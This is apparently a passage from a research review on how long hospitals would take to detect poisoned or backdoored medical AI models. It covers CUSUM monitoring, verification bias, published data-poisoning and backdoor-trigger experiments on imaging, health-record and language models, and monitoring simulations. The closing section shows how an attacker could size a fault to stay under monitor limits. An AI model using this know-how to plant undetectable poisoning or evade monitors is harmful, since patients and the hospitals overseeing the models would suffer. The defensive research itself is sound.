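If ten networks the size of the one in the example used the same faulty model and combined their results, the 5 per cent subgroup would have 500 cancers a year, and counting 20 would take about two weeks instead of five months. The 204-day lag would stay the same because the missed cancers would grow no faster, so the total time would fall only from nearly a year to about seven months. Adding more hospitals could shorten the total by at most about two more weeks.

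Pooling helps small groups most, because most of their delay comes from waiting for enough cases. England's screening programme diagnosed 2,228 lung cancers in the year to March 2025. A group with 1 per cent of them would have about 22, so a national monitor would still need around 20 months to count 38. Missing ethnicity data could lengthen the wait. Lee and colleagues had none for 32.6 per cent of the people eligible for a lung health check at the early sites. If the same share of cancers lacked it, the count would take two and a half years. The real effect is probably smaller, because the programme recorded ethnicity more often for people who got further through screening.

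Hospitals can pool results without exchanging patient records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system set up at two NHS trusts that processes data locally and shares only aggregates, although it tracks the models' outputs rather than patients' outcomes.

Pooling results can also hide a fault. Suppose the trigger is a mark left by scanners in only one of the ten networks. Using its own data, that network could detect the 20-point drop in its subgroup after five months. In the pooled data the drop is two points, and detecting it takes about 1,470 cancers and nearly three years. Hospitals that pool their outcomes should therefore keep checking their own figures.

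### Keeping a running total

The sample-size formula assumes that the hospital waits for a fixed number of cancers and tests once. In practice, a monitoring team would want to test every month, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. For this reason, Gomon and colleagues advise against repeating a one-off comparison over successive periods.

A CUSUM chart is designed for continuous checking. It keeps a running total of the evidence that performance has worsened, updated with each new case. Hubig and colleagues give the standard weights. In the example, a sound model misses 10 per cent of cancers and the faulty one misses 30 per cent, so each miss adds the logarithm of 0.3/0.1, which is 1.10. Each cancer the model finds adds the logarithm of 0.7/0.9, which is −0.25. The total never drops below zero. Otherwise, years of good performance could push it far below zero, and a fault introduced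 by an update would go unnoticed until enough misses had raised it again.

With an alarm limit of 3, eight cancers from the subgroup might go like this:

| Cancer | Model's result | Change | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Found | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | Found | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Found | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Missed | +1.10 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Missed | +1.10 | 2.80 |
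| 7 | Found | −0.25 | 2.55 |
| 8 | Missed | +1.10 | 3.65 (alarm) |

Four misses in eight cancers is unusually many, even at 70 per cent sensitivity. On average, the chart would take about 17 cancers, or four months, to reach the limit with the faulty model. With a sound model, it would take about 240 cancers on average, giving a false alarm roughly every five years.

At that rate, a hospital running 20 such charts would have about four false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 6 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, or about one every five years across all 20 charts. The average delay for the faulty model then roughly doubles, to between eight and nine months, plus the outcome lag. The trade-off is favourable because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

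Hubig and colleagues point out that the average time to a false alarm can mislead, because the time varies widely. With the limit at 3, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is nearly one in five. They prefer to fix that chance directly. They simulate many series of results from a sound process, note the highest total each series reaches, and choose a limit that only, say, 5 per cent of them exceed. Luis and colleagues set their limits in a similar way.

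No choice of limit makes up for a lack of cases. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, small hospitals treated seven relevant patients a year, and most of their charts gave no alarm within the year even when care had worsened. A 1 per cent subgroup with ten cancers a year has much the same problem. Researchers who have tried CUSUM charts on clinical models, including Kundu and colleagues, have mostly used simulated streams in which cases arrive much faster.

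The chart also depends on the order in which results arrive. If the hospital plots each cancer on the day of its diagnosis, the cancers the model found appear first, after about 43 days on the Leeds figures, and the misses appear months later. For the first half-year the total would stay near zero and the model would look almost perfect. The hospital can avoid this by plotting patients by scan date, but it then has to wait until each patient's follow-up period ends. Gomon and colleagues' software includes charts that update continuously using the time to each event, so a death on day 20 counts that day even if the follow-up period is a year. Adapting these charts to missed cancers would take some care, because the hospital doesn't know which of the patients it is following have cancer.

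### Misses that nobody counts

The worked example assumed that the hospital eventually confirms every cancer. In practice, patients whom the model clears have fewer tests, so the hospital confirms most of the cancers the model finds but only some of those it misses. This verification bias makes sensitivity look higher than it is.

In the subgroup, the faulty model finds 35 of the year's 50 cancers and misses 15. Suppose only a third of the misses come to light while the hospital is still following the patients. The hospital then knows of 40 cancers, 35 of them found by the model, and calculates a sensitivity of 87.5 per cent instead of 70. That looks only slightly below the expected 90 per cent. Confirming the shortfall would take about 950 known cancers, or 24 years at 40 a year.

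The hospital could detect the fault much sooner by using a benchmark with the same incomplete follow-up. A sound model measured this way would appear to have a sensitivity of about 96 per cent, and the hospital could distinguish the faulty model from it after 43 known cancers, or 13 months. A benchmark from other patients at the same hospital may therefore be better than one from a fully verified test set, provided that doctors follow up every group equally well. If the affected group also has poorer access to care, fewer of its missed cancers will be found, and the comparison will again make the model look better than it is.

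In breast screening, measured sensitivity depends heavily on how long patients are followed. Warren and colleagues tested a workflow in which AI replaced the second of two mammogram readers, and they counted cancers for 39 months. The AI workflow caught 92.3 per cent of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found. When they added the cancers that surfaced between appointments or at the next screening three years later, the sensitivity of the same decisions fell to 49.2 per cent. The lower figure understates the workflow's accuracy, because some of the added cancers were not yet visible at the original screening. Still, a hospital that counted only the cancers found at that screening would have known of fewer than half of the total.

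Rescanning everyone reveals most of the missed cases, but it takes time and resources. *Results of three-year mass screening programme for lung cancer* describes a mobile CT programme that rescanned people each year. The programme found 22 cancers in 1996, and later scans showed that it should have found 40, a sensitivity of 55 per cent. The researchers could not calculate a reliable figure for 1998 because the following year's repeat scans covered only people living in the city.

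Treatment prompted by a model's warning can also distort monitoring. If a sepsis model flags a patient and the doctor gives antibiotics early, the patient may never develop septic shock, and the warning will look like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines monitoring only untreated patients to avoid this problem. Those patients are mostly the ones the model considered low-risk, so measures such as overall accuracy become biased, and the monitor may raise more false alarms or take longer to detect a real decline in the model's performance.

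They show that a hospital can still track how often a given prediction turns out to be right, if the reasons for treating some patients and not others stay the same over time. The bias from treatment is then the same before and after a change in the model's performance, so it cancels out when the two periods are compared. This works for a model that deteriorates in use, but not for one that was poisoned before release.

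*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that the usual audits of disagreements between readers are no longer possible once radiologists stop reading the scans a model clears. Radiologists can instead re-read a random sample of the cleared scans, but the sample has to be large. In the example, the faulty model misses about 3 cancers in every 1,000 cleared scans from the subgroup, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a sound model. Telling the two apart would take around 2,500 re-readings, or half of the subgroup's scans in a year, if the radiologists spotted every cancer the model had missed. A random sample from all patients would need to be 20 times larger to include that many scans from the subgroup.

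## Experiments with deliberately poisoned medical models

The worked example assumed that poisoning had cut one group's sensitivity from 90 to 70 per cent. Researchers have tested the actual effects by deliberately poisoning medical models and checking which measurements revealed the damage.

### Chest X-ray models that fail one group

The most detailed experiment on patient groups is Kulkarni and colleagues' attack on chest X-ray labels. For each of their 17 groups, they corrupted 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pneumonia labels. At each level they trained five models on different splits of the data and tested them on about 5,500 images.

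When the researchers corrupted three-quarters of the women's pneumonia labels, women's false-negative rate rose significantly, but overall performance did not change significantly. Patients under 20 showed the same pattern. With half of their labels corrupted, their false-negative rate was still 4 percentage points below the rate for all patients, but with three-quarters corrupted, it was 5 points above.

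A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, particularly in the attack on women. Women accounted for 41 per cent of the test images, so a large rise in their false-negative rate has to raise the overall rate, but with five models at each level that overall rise could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Patients under 20 accounted for only 8 per cent, so the claim that overall figures hide the attack is more convincing for small groups like this one.

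To summarise each attack, the researchers calculated a vulnerability score from how quickly the targeted group fell behind the overall model as they corrupted more labels. A positive score means that the group fell behind. The scores are slopes, so they can't be read as error rates. The researchers also ran the poisoned models on two large outside datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC:

| Targeted group | Original dataset | CheXpert | MIMIC |
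| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The fault carried over to other hospitals' patients, except in the under-20s. It also stayed mostly within the targeted group, although the scores for men and women exaggerate how well it was contained. When the researchers targeted women, men scored −3.91, exactly the women's score with the sign reversed. With only two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so if women do worse than average, men must do better than average. The researchers report that men's results held up, but the score alone can't show this.

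Attacks on narrower groups were less precise. When the researchers targeted girls and young women under 20, that group's score was −0.18, while males of the same age scored 1.99. The model may have learned the error for young patients in general, but the scores are also noisy because the targeted group had only 433 training images. A hospital would notice this fault in boys and young men. It could still withdraw the model, but it would be wrong about which group the attacker meant to harm.

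Two other network designs gave similar results for age, with under-20s the most vulnerable group and people aged 40 to 60 the least. In both designs, men were more vulnerable than women, the reverse of the original result, so there is little reason to think either sex is an easier target.

### How far "undetectable" is true

Kulkarni and colleagues' attacks were "undetectable" only in the overall figures. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a newer attack that isn't specific to medicine, and states that it may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. This attack adds specially constructed examples to the training data instead of changing labels, and it also widens the gap between groups with little effect on accuracy.

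The chest X-ray results show several ways a hospital could stratify its results and still miss the fault. One is to use the wrong measure. Many evaluations report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which summarises how well a model ranks patients with a disease above patients without it. Among the under-20s, AUROC did not change significantly even with three-quarters of the labels corrupted, although the false-negative rate did. This can happen if poisoning lowers all the young patients' scores together. Suppose the model flags anyone who scores above 0.5. If a sick child's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and a healthy child's from 0.3 to 0.1, the sick child still ranks higher, but the model no longer flags that child.

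Comparing under-20s with other patients can also fail to reveal an attack. The model originally missed fewer cases in under-20s than average, so an attacker could raise their false-negative rate just enough to match everyone else's. The researchers point out that this would leave no significant difference between groups. A hospital would notice only if it knew how well an unpoisoned model should perform in young patients, which it may not know if the model was poisoned before release.

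Re-reading the films that the model has cleared gives a different measure, the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared patients who have the disease. As the corrupted share of women's labels rose from a quarter to three-quarters, their false omission rate went from 0.5 percentage points below the overall rate to 0.8 above, and neither difference was significant. A hospital that compared women with everyone else in this way would have found very little evidence of a problem.

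A stratified check also needs correct labels. The researchers corrupted both the training set and the validation set, which developers use to check a model during training. A developer who calculated each group's false-negative rate on the validation set would have counted many of the misses as correct. At the highest level of corruption, the targeted group would have had no cases labeled as pneumonia, so the developer could not have calculated its false-negative rate, and the missing rate should have made them suspicious. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), in which researchers mislabeled mammograms, raises a related concern about clinical use. When hospitals choose the threshold above which a model flags a patient, they need to know whether the validation data has the same faulty labels.

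The outside datasets contained no children, but their "0 to 20" age band still held 1,702 images in CheXpert and 1,489 in MIMIC, presumably from patients aged 18 to 20. The model treated these patients much like those aged 20 to 40, so an auditor would have seen a well-populated band with a normal result. Checking the ages within each band would have revealed that no children were included.

The main results exclude patients over 80, who accounted for only about 224 images in the training set and 50 in the test set. In both outside datasets, however, they accounted for 16 per cent of the images. A developer could easily release a model without being able to test it on a group that makes up a sixth of a hospital's patients. The hospital would then have enough of these patients to check the model's performance on them itself, which is a reason to do so early.

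### Faults that depend on recognising the group

Corrupted labels can selectively harm one group only if the model can distinguish it from the others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a test of this on several imaging datasets. The researchers mislabeled 25 per cent of the positive cases in one group, trained ten models on the corrupted data and ten on clean data, and tested them all on clean data. When a classifier could not easily identify the group from the images (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly. The model had learned the correct pattern from the other patients and applied it to everyone. When the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more in the mislabeled group.

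The lung cancer experiment in *Towards Fair Medical AI* is an extreme case. The researchers used a general model that reduces each CT scan to 1,408 numbers, from which a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex 99.4 per cent of the time. As they corrupted more of the men's cancer labels, the difference in sensitivity between the sexes rose to nearly 1, meaning that the model found almost every cancer in one sex and almost none in the other. They then altered the numbers so that a classifier could identify sex only 64.7 per cent of the time. After this change, the same attack produced a difference of at most 0.046.

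This result supports the chest X-ray findings on a different disease and type of scan, although the two teams share an author, so it isn't a fully independent replication. It also helps a hospital decide which groups to monitor, because corrupted labels are most likely to harm groups that a network can recognise from the scan, such as those defined by age or sex. An attacker who wants to harm some other set of patients can use a trigger.

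### Backdoors in health records and images

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. They used the records of 21,139 patients, each with 17 kinds of measurement from the first 48 hours. Their trigger was a pattern of small changes to those measurements. They designed the changes to vary over time as real readings do, so blood pressure could change but height hardly would, and they left missing values missing.

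When at most 5 per cent of the training records were poisoned, adding the trigger to a new record changed the prediction 97 per cent of the time on average across three types of model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on records without the trigger. The attack worked about equally well for causing false alarms and for hiding patients who were likely to die.

This attacker has to add the trigger to each victim's record, so they can choose victims individually. Stratified monitoring could miss victims scattered across every group, but if the attacker chose only patients from one ethnic group, a hospital that stratified by ethnicity could see that group's error rate rise. Joe and colleagues tested neither situation. They measured how often the trigger worked, which they could do because they knew what it was.

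Backdoors in imaging models can reduce ordinary performance. *Birds look like cars* (2025) tested backdoors in skin lesion and bone X-ray models, using a type of network designed to be easy to interpret. The triggers worked about 85 per cent of the time, but the attack reduced accuracy by up to five percentage points. A developer with a clean version for comparison might well notice a drop of that size, but a hospital that had only seen the poisoned version would not.

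*BAPLe++* (2026) describes a newer attack on medical foundation models that users adapt with a learned "prompt", a small add-on that steers the model towards a particular task. The attacker hides the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged, so a hospital could confirm that its copy of the model was genuine and still have the fault. The attacker wants the adapted model to pass validation, which normally uses only clean data.

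### How many corrupted examples an attack needs

The best evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from general language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

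The researchers also poisoned existing models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not settle whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned examples.

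Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, and their result doesn't apply to corrupted labels, because there the attacker has to outweigh the correct examples from the same group. If a fifth of each group's X-rays in the pneumonia experiment were positive, corrupting three-quarters of those labels would require changing about 1,200 labels for women and 160 for the under-20s, in a training set of only 18,507 images.

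Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with several language models and a small classifier of handwritten digits. For the classifier, they added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The trained model misread other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The model probably learned from the extra images that the wrong label went with the patch rather than the shape of the digit.

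These experiments did not use medical data, but many medical models learn from data contributed by several hospitals. If the effect also occurs with medical data, a developer might train a trial model on one hospital's data, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when training on all the hospitals' data combined.

### Medical language models

Ordinary tests have also missed poisoning in language models that answer medical questions. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team added medical misinformation to a large public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, and the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*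 describes a similar result and concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal.

Other attacks have also left benchmark performance largely unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on poisoned examples did not markedly lower benchmark performance. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights directly, rather than poisoning its training data. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

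In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recommend the wrong treatments to breast cancer patients. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, one poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of loperamide. Measures of fluency and coherence could hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones. Fluency measures would not be expected to, since a recommendation of the wrong drug can be well written. But overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the model fine-tuned on patients' notes, so the researchers' conclusion that standard measures of text quality can hardly detect the poisoning does not hold for every measure they used.

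A pharmacist could catch this error before it affected the patient. Subtler misinformation might get past a busy clinician, and the hospital might then need outcome data to detect it. The affected patients would share a diagnosis or symptom, so a hospital that stratified outcomes only by age, sex and ethnicity could miss the pattern.

### The experiment nobody has done

None of these researchers followed a poisoned model through clinical use to measure how long the poisoning took to discover, and we found no others who did. Chang and colleagues surveyed 109 studies that tested attacks or defences on healthcare data, but about 39 per cent dealt with altering the inputs to a finished model. Only about 2 per cent dealt with predicting disease risk, where outcomes can take years to arrive.

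Researchers could measure part of the delay using old records, without risk to patients. The scans in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, for example, come from a completed lung screening trial, and the researchers already know who had cancer within one year and within two. They could run a poisoned model on the scans in the order they were taken, add each diagnosis to a CUSUM chart on the date it was made, and count the months until the alarm. This would measure the time to a statistical signal, but not how long hospital staff would take to believe it.

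## Tests of monitoring methods on simulated failures

Researchers can measure detection delay by creating the fault themselves. They feed a monitor a stream of cases, degrade the model's performance at a chosen point and count how many more cases pass before the alarm sounds. The published tests mostly simulate drift rather than poisoning, and they report delays in batches or patients, so the results need some conversion before they apply to a hospital with a poisoned model.

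### A mammography alarm within two batches

The shortest delays come from Kundu and colleagues, who used a CUSUM chart to track the sensitivity of a mammography model. They drew 200 successive batches of 1,000 images from a dataset of 217,672 mammograms. The mix of patients in the first 100 batches roughly matched the whole dataset. In each later batch, they raised one group's share by 30 percentage points. They did this for two groups in which the model's sensitivity appeared lower than average: Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, and women aged 80 or over.

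The chart detected the change for Pacific Islander women after one batch, with one false alarm, and for the older women after two batches, with four false alarms. (The appendix lists the false alarms as a rate, but they are counts.) An examination produces about four images, so a batch is roughly 260 examinations, and a busy screening service could fill two batches in two weeks.

A real hospital would wait much longer, partly because the correct answers in this test came with the images. A mammogram counted as positive if a radiologist had scored it as suspicious or worse, so nobody had to wait for a missed cancer to be discovered. If the radiologist and the model both missed a cancer, the model's result counted as correct.

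The batches also contained far more evidence about small groups than a hospital would have. The dataset has only 67 positive images from Pacific Islander women. After the change, each batch needed about 12, so the researchers reused images. Over 100 batches, each image would appear about 18 times.

The test also differs from poisoning in that it changed the mix of patients, not the model. Pacific Islander women, whom the model already served badly, suddenly went from under 1 per cent of images to about 31 per cent. This lowered the model's overall sensitivity even though it got no worse for anyone. Poisoning raises the error rate within one group while the mix of patients stays the same.

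This chart would probably miss such a fault. Kundu and colleagues set its allowance, the drop in sensitivity it ignores, at six percentage points. Pacific Islander women account for under 1 per cent of the positive images, so a model that missed all their cancers would lower overall sensitivity by less than one point. Missing every cancer in women aged 80 or over would lower it by about four points, still within the allowance.

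A separate chart for each group would solve this problem, but some groups would have almost no data. The 19 positive images from American Indian and Alaska Native women are one in every 11,500 mammograms. At that rate, a chart for this group would receive a new positive image every 11 or 12 batches, and collecting 20 of them would take around 60,000 examinations. Collecting 20 separate cancers could take longer, because several of the images may show the same woman's cancer.

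### A fault inside one group

Roy and colleagues simulated a fault closer to poisoning. In synthetic data, they used a CUSUM chart, updated after every 1,200 patients, to track the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. From the twentieth update, they gradually lowered the model's scores for Medicaid and uninsured patients whom it had been flagging correctly. They repeated the test for 16 diseases in three randomly generated cohorts, with three alarm thresholds set as multiples of the gap's normal variation.

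| Alarm threshold | Faults detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 |

The averages leave out the faults that the chart never detected, so they make the stricter thresholds look better than they are.

The 3,000 patients seen during the delay provided a lot of evidence. The affected group made up about 30 per cent of the cohort, and 17 to 38 per cent of patients had the disease, depending on the task, so the 3,000 would include at least 150 sick people from the group. It would take three years to see as many cases in the 5 per cent subgroup in the lung cancer example, which has 50 cancers a year.

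At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight undetected faults came from another. Each run set its threshold from its own early data. The cohort with most of the undetected faults had the noisiest early data and so got the highest threshold, which made its faults harder to detect. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not transfer to another. This result gives hospitals a reason to check a vendor's alarm settings on their own patients, but with only three cohorts, all from the same generator, it is little evidence of how often those settings would fail.

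The audit found no statistically significant gap between age groups for any of the 16 diseases. However, the gap averaged 11 percentage points, and the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so this result does not rule out a real disparity. In a separate test, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was given the wrong columns of data to examine. It reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs, although there was one in every run.

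### When doctors act on the warning

These simulations leave out performativity, the distortion that arises when doctors act on a model's warnings. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies it using a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment within five days for any patient they are worried about.

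Suppose 200 patients in one group would be readmitted if nobody had a follow-up appointment. A sound model flags 160 of them and a poisoned model flags 100. Doctors book an appointment for every flagged patient, and the appointments prevent half of the flagged patients' readmissions.

| | Sound model | Poisoned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would be readmitted without follow-up | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 160 | 100 |
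| True sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Flagged and still readmitted | 80 | 50 |
| Not flagged and readmitted | 40 | 100 |
| Sensitivity in the hospital's records | 67% | 33% |

A hospital expecting 80 per cent sensitivity would conclude that its sound model had deteriorated, when in fact the appointments were working. The poisoned model still looks much worse than the sound one, so the hospital could detect the fault by comparing this group with others if the appointments helped every group equally.

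Doctors' judgment can make the fault harder to detect. Suppose they recognise 60 of the 100 patients the poisoned model missed and book appointments for them. If this prevents 30 readmissions, the model's recorded sensitivity rises from 33 to 42 per cent. The patients benefit, but the hospital has less evidence of the fault.

One correction is to withhold appointments from some flagged patients at random. If one in five goes without, about 32 of the sound model's 160 correctly flagged patients will be in that fifth, and all 32 will be readmitted. Counting each of them five times gives 160, the true number. But the appointments would have prevented 16 of those readmissions, which is a lot of harm to accept for better monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that ethical and regulatory considerations can restrict the use of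 untreated comparison groups.

Alternatively, the hospital can let doctors decide as usual, then estimate how likely each patient was to get an appointment. Some of these methods require a "pre-monitoring" phase, in which staff use the model while the hospital learns their habits. If the model was poisoned before release, it harms patients throughout this phase. The hospital must also assume that it has recorded everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which it cannot verify. The estimates work only if some patients of every kind go without treatment, and this becomes less likely as the model gets more accurate.

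Feng and colleagues compared six corrected procedures with a naive one that ignored the problem. Each corrected procedure used either randomised or ordinary data to monitor one of three things: the average reliability of the model's predictions, their reliability in groups chosen in advance, or whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group. The researchers simulated a sudden change in risk for all patients or only some.

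The naive procedure was the fastest when the change affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some cases when it didn't. Checking for predictions that were too extreme was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, and it doesn't need a pre-monitoring phase. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been slightly wrong about a small group from the start. Randomising helped in some cases and slowed detection in others. The smallest affected group in these simulations was 35 per cent of patients, so the results may not hold for the much smaller groups an attacker might choose.

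The earlier study by Feng and colleagues, on monitoring only untreated patients, shows how doctors' trust in a model can lengthen the delay before an alarm. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk was largest among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with doctors who ignored the model, because few of the affected patients remained untreated. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference to the delay.

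Missed cancers are different because the harmed patients are those the model cleared. When clinicians trust the model, these patients go untreated and so stay in the monitored group, although their outcomes become known late.

### Real records and late outcomes

The same study also tested monitoring on real patients' records, and the alarm came after a much longer delay. The researchers trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from the University of California, San Francisco. They then replayed later patients' records in order, beginning with those from mid-December 2019. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and reached the alarm limit roughly half a year later.

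Hospitals usually know within a day or so whether a patient has been sick after an operation, so almost all of this delay came from the time needed to accumulate evidence. Nobody introduced the fault deliberately, so its starting date is only an estimate from the chart. The researchers suggest changes in anti-nausea medication, in the kinds of patients having surgery and in patients' health during the pandemic as possible causes. A group making up 5 per cent of the 2,434 patients in the dataset would have had only about 120 people, so the chart would have had little chance of detecting a change confined to that group.

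Updating a model can also delay the alarm. In simulations with a large change in risk, continual retraining added 80 patients to the median delay. With a smaller change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often corrected the model first. That is a good result when the cause is drift, but if someone is poisoning the retraining data, each update could make the model worse.

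*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) isolates the effect of waiting for outcomes. The researchers gradually degraded a mental health model and set an alarm to sound when its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5 per cent. With immediate outcomes, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. Waiting a week for outcomes delayed the alarm by several simulation steps, and with a wait of a month or a year it never sounded. But the simulation covered only about five weeks, so an alarm that depended on outcomes a year away could not have sounded. The result illustrates outcome lag but does not measure how much evidence the alarm would need once the outcomes arrived.

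Hospitals can shorten the wait by using substitute outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Local staff can inspect cases where the two disagree. The review warns that the extracted diagnoses may themselves be wrong. They would be least useful if the radiologist saw the imaging model's result first and agreed with it, because the report would then repeat any mistake the model made.

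Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence, without using outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, reports that such estimates typically overstate performance when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. A poisoned model that confidently cleared sick patients would probably receive a high accuracy estimate.

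### Searching for groups that nobody listed

All these monitors need someone to decide in advance which groups to watch. Automated searches look for failing groups without that decision. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a model that looks for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, which was trained and tested on a dataset of 223,228 images. A general-purpose image model reduced each test image to a set of numbers, and a clustering algorithm used those numbers and the heart model's predictions to sort the images into 15 groups.

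Sensitivity ranged from 39 to 60 per cent across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age, race and X-ray angle, and from 10 to 98 per cent across the 15 discovered groups. The lowest figure came from a group in which men with a high body mass index were overrepresented. Sensitivity was 48 per cent for men overall and 47 per cent for the most obese patients, so auditing sex or body mass index alone would not have revealed this result.

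The sensitivity range of 10 to 98 per cent exaggerates how much the search found, because the algorithm sorted images partly by the model's own predictions. The group with 98 per cent sensitivity consisted largely of images the model had called positive. The model also called nearly all the healthy patients in that group positive, so the high sensitivity isn't a sign of good performance. A group made up mostly of negative predictions will likewise tend to have low sensitivity. The 10 per cent figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 20 per cent.

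A better test is to plant a hidden group and see whether the search finds it. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports such a test, using artificial features in the images. The standard audit had information about only one of these features and missed the true performance gap, but the discovered groups that best matched the hidden ones revealed it. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors, since a trigger is also a feature missing from the records. However, an attacker could still choose a trigger too faint for the clustering to detect.

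Investigators may not be able to tell what the members of a discovered group have in common. Two of Bissoto and colleagues' groups had similar recorded characteristics, including tubes or other devices visible on the X-ray, but sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that discovered groups may be hard to interpret clinically. A hospital could still send any new image that falls into such a group to a radiologist.

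Like other audits, these searches need correct diagnoses. Both studies searched fixed datasets, so they don't show how long a hospital would wait before it could detect a subgroup for which the AI was failing. Dolin and colleagues list scarce outcomes and identifying affected subgroups as open problems.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a test of whether a model has become much worse for any sufficiently large group. SHIFT compares the model's errors in two datasets, such as those from two hospitals or two periods. It needs less data than a full search because it can determine whether such a group exists without identifying everyone affected. The user must first choose the smallest group that matters and the largest decline to tolerate. The researchers argue that without these limits, staff would learn to ignore the system because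 of alarms about negligible changes.

### A fault designed to stay below the limits

An attacker can choose a group and a fault size that stay within the monitor's limits. Suppose a hospital applies SHIFT's two limits to sensitivity, ignoring groups smaller than 5 per cent of patients and tolerating drops of up to 10 percentage points. A group of 1 per cent would be too small to test directly, but its patients also belong to larger groups that the hospital does test. If sensitivity in the small group fell by 60 points, a 5 per cent group containing it would show a drop of 12 points, which is over the limit. A fall of 50 points would produce a drop of exactly 10 points and pass.

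In a network with 1,000 cancers a year, the attack that passes would cause about five extra missed cancers a year. The limits therefore restrict the harm that a fault in a small group can do undetected, but don't eliminate it. This conclusion assumes unlimited data. A real 5 per cent group would have only 50 cancers a year, too few for the hospital to reliably distinguish a 12-point drop from a 10-point drop, so an attacker could do more harm undetected than the limits suggest.

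Which group the attacker chooses matters as much as the group's size. Jagielski and colleagues selected some of their targets by clustering, a method Bissoto and colleagues also used to search for failures. The fault would be obvious if the hospital's clusters matched the attacker's, but if the attacker's group were split among many of the hospital's clusters, each would contain only a few of the extra errors.

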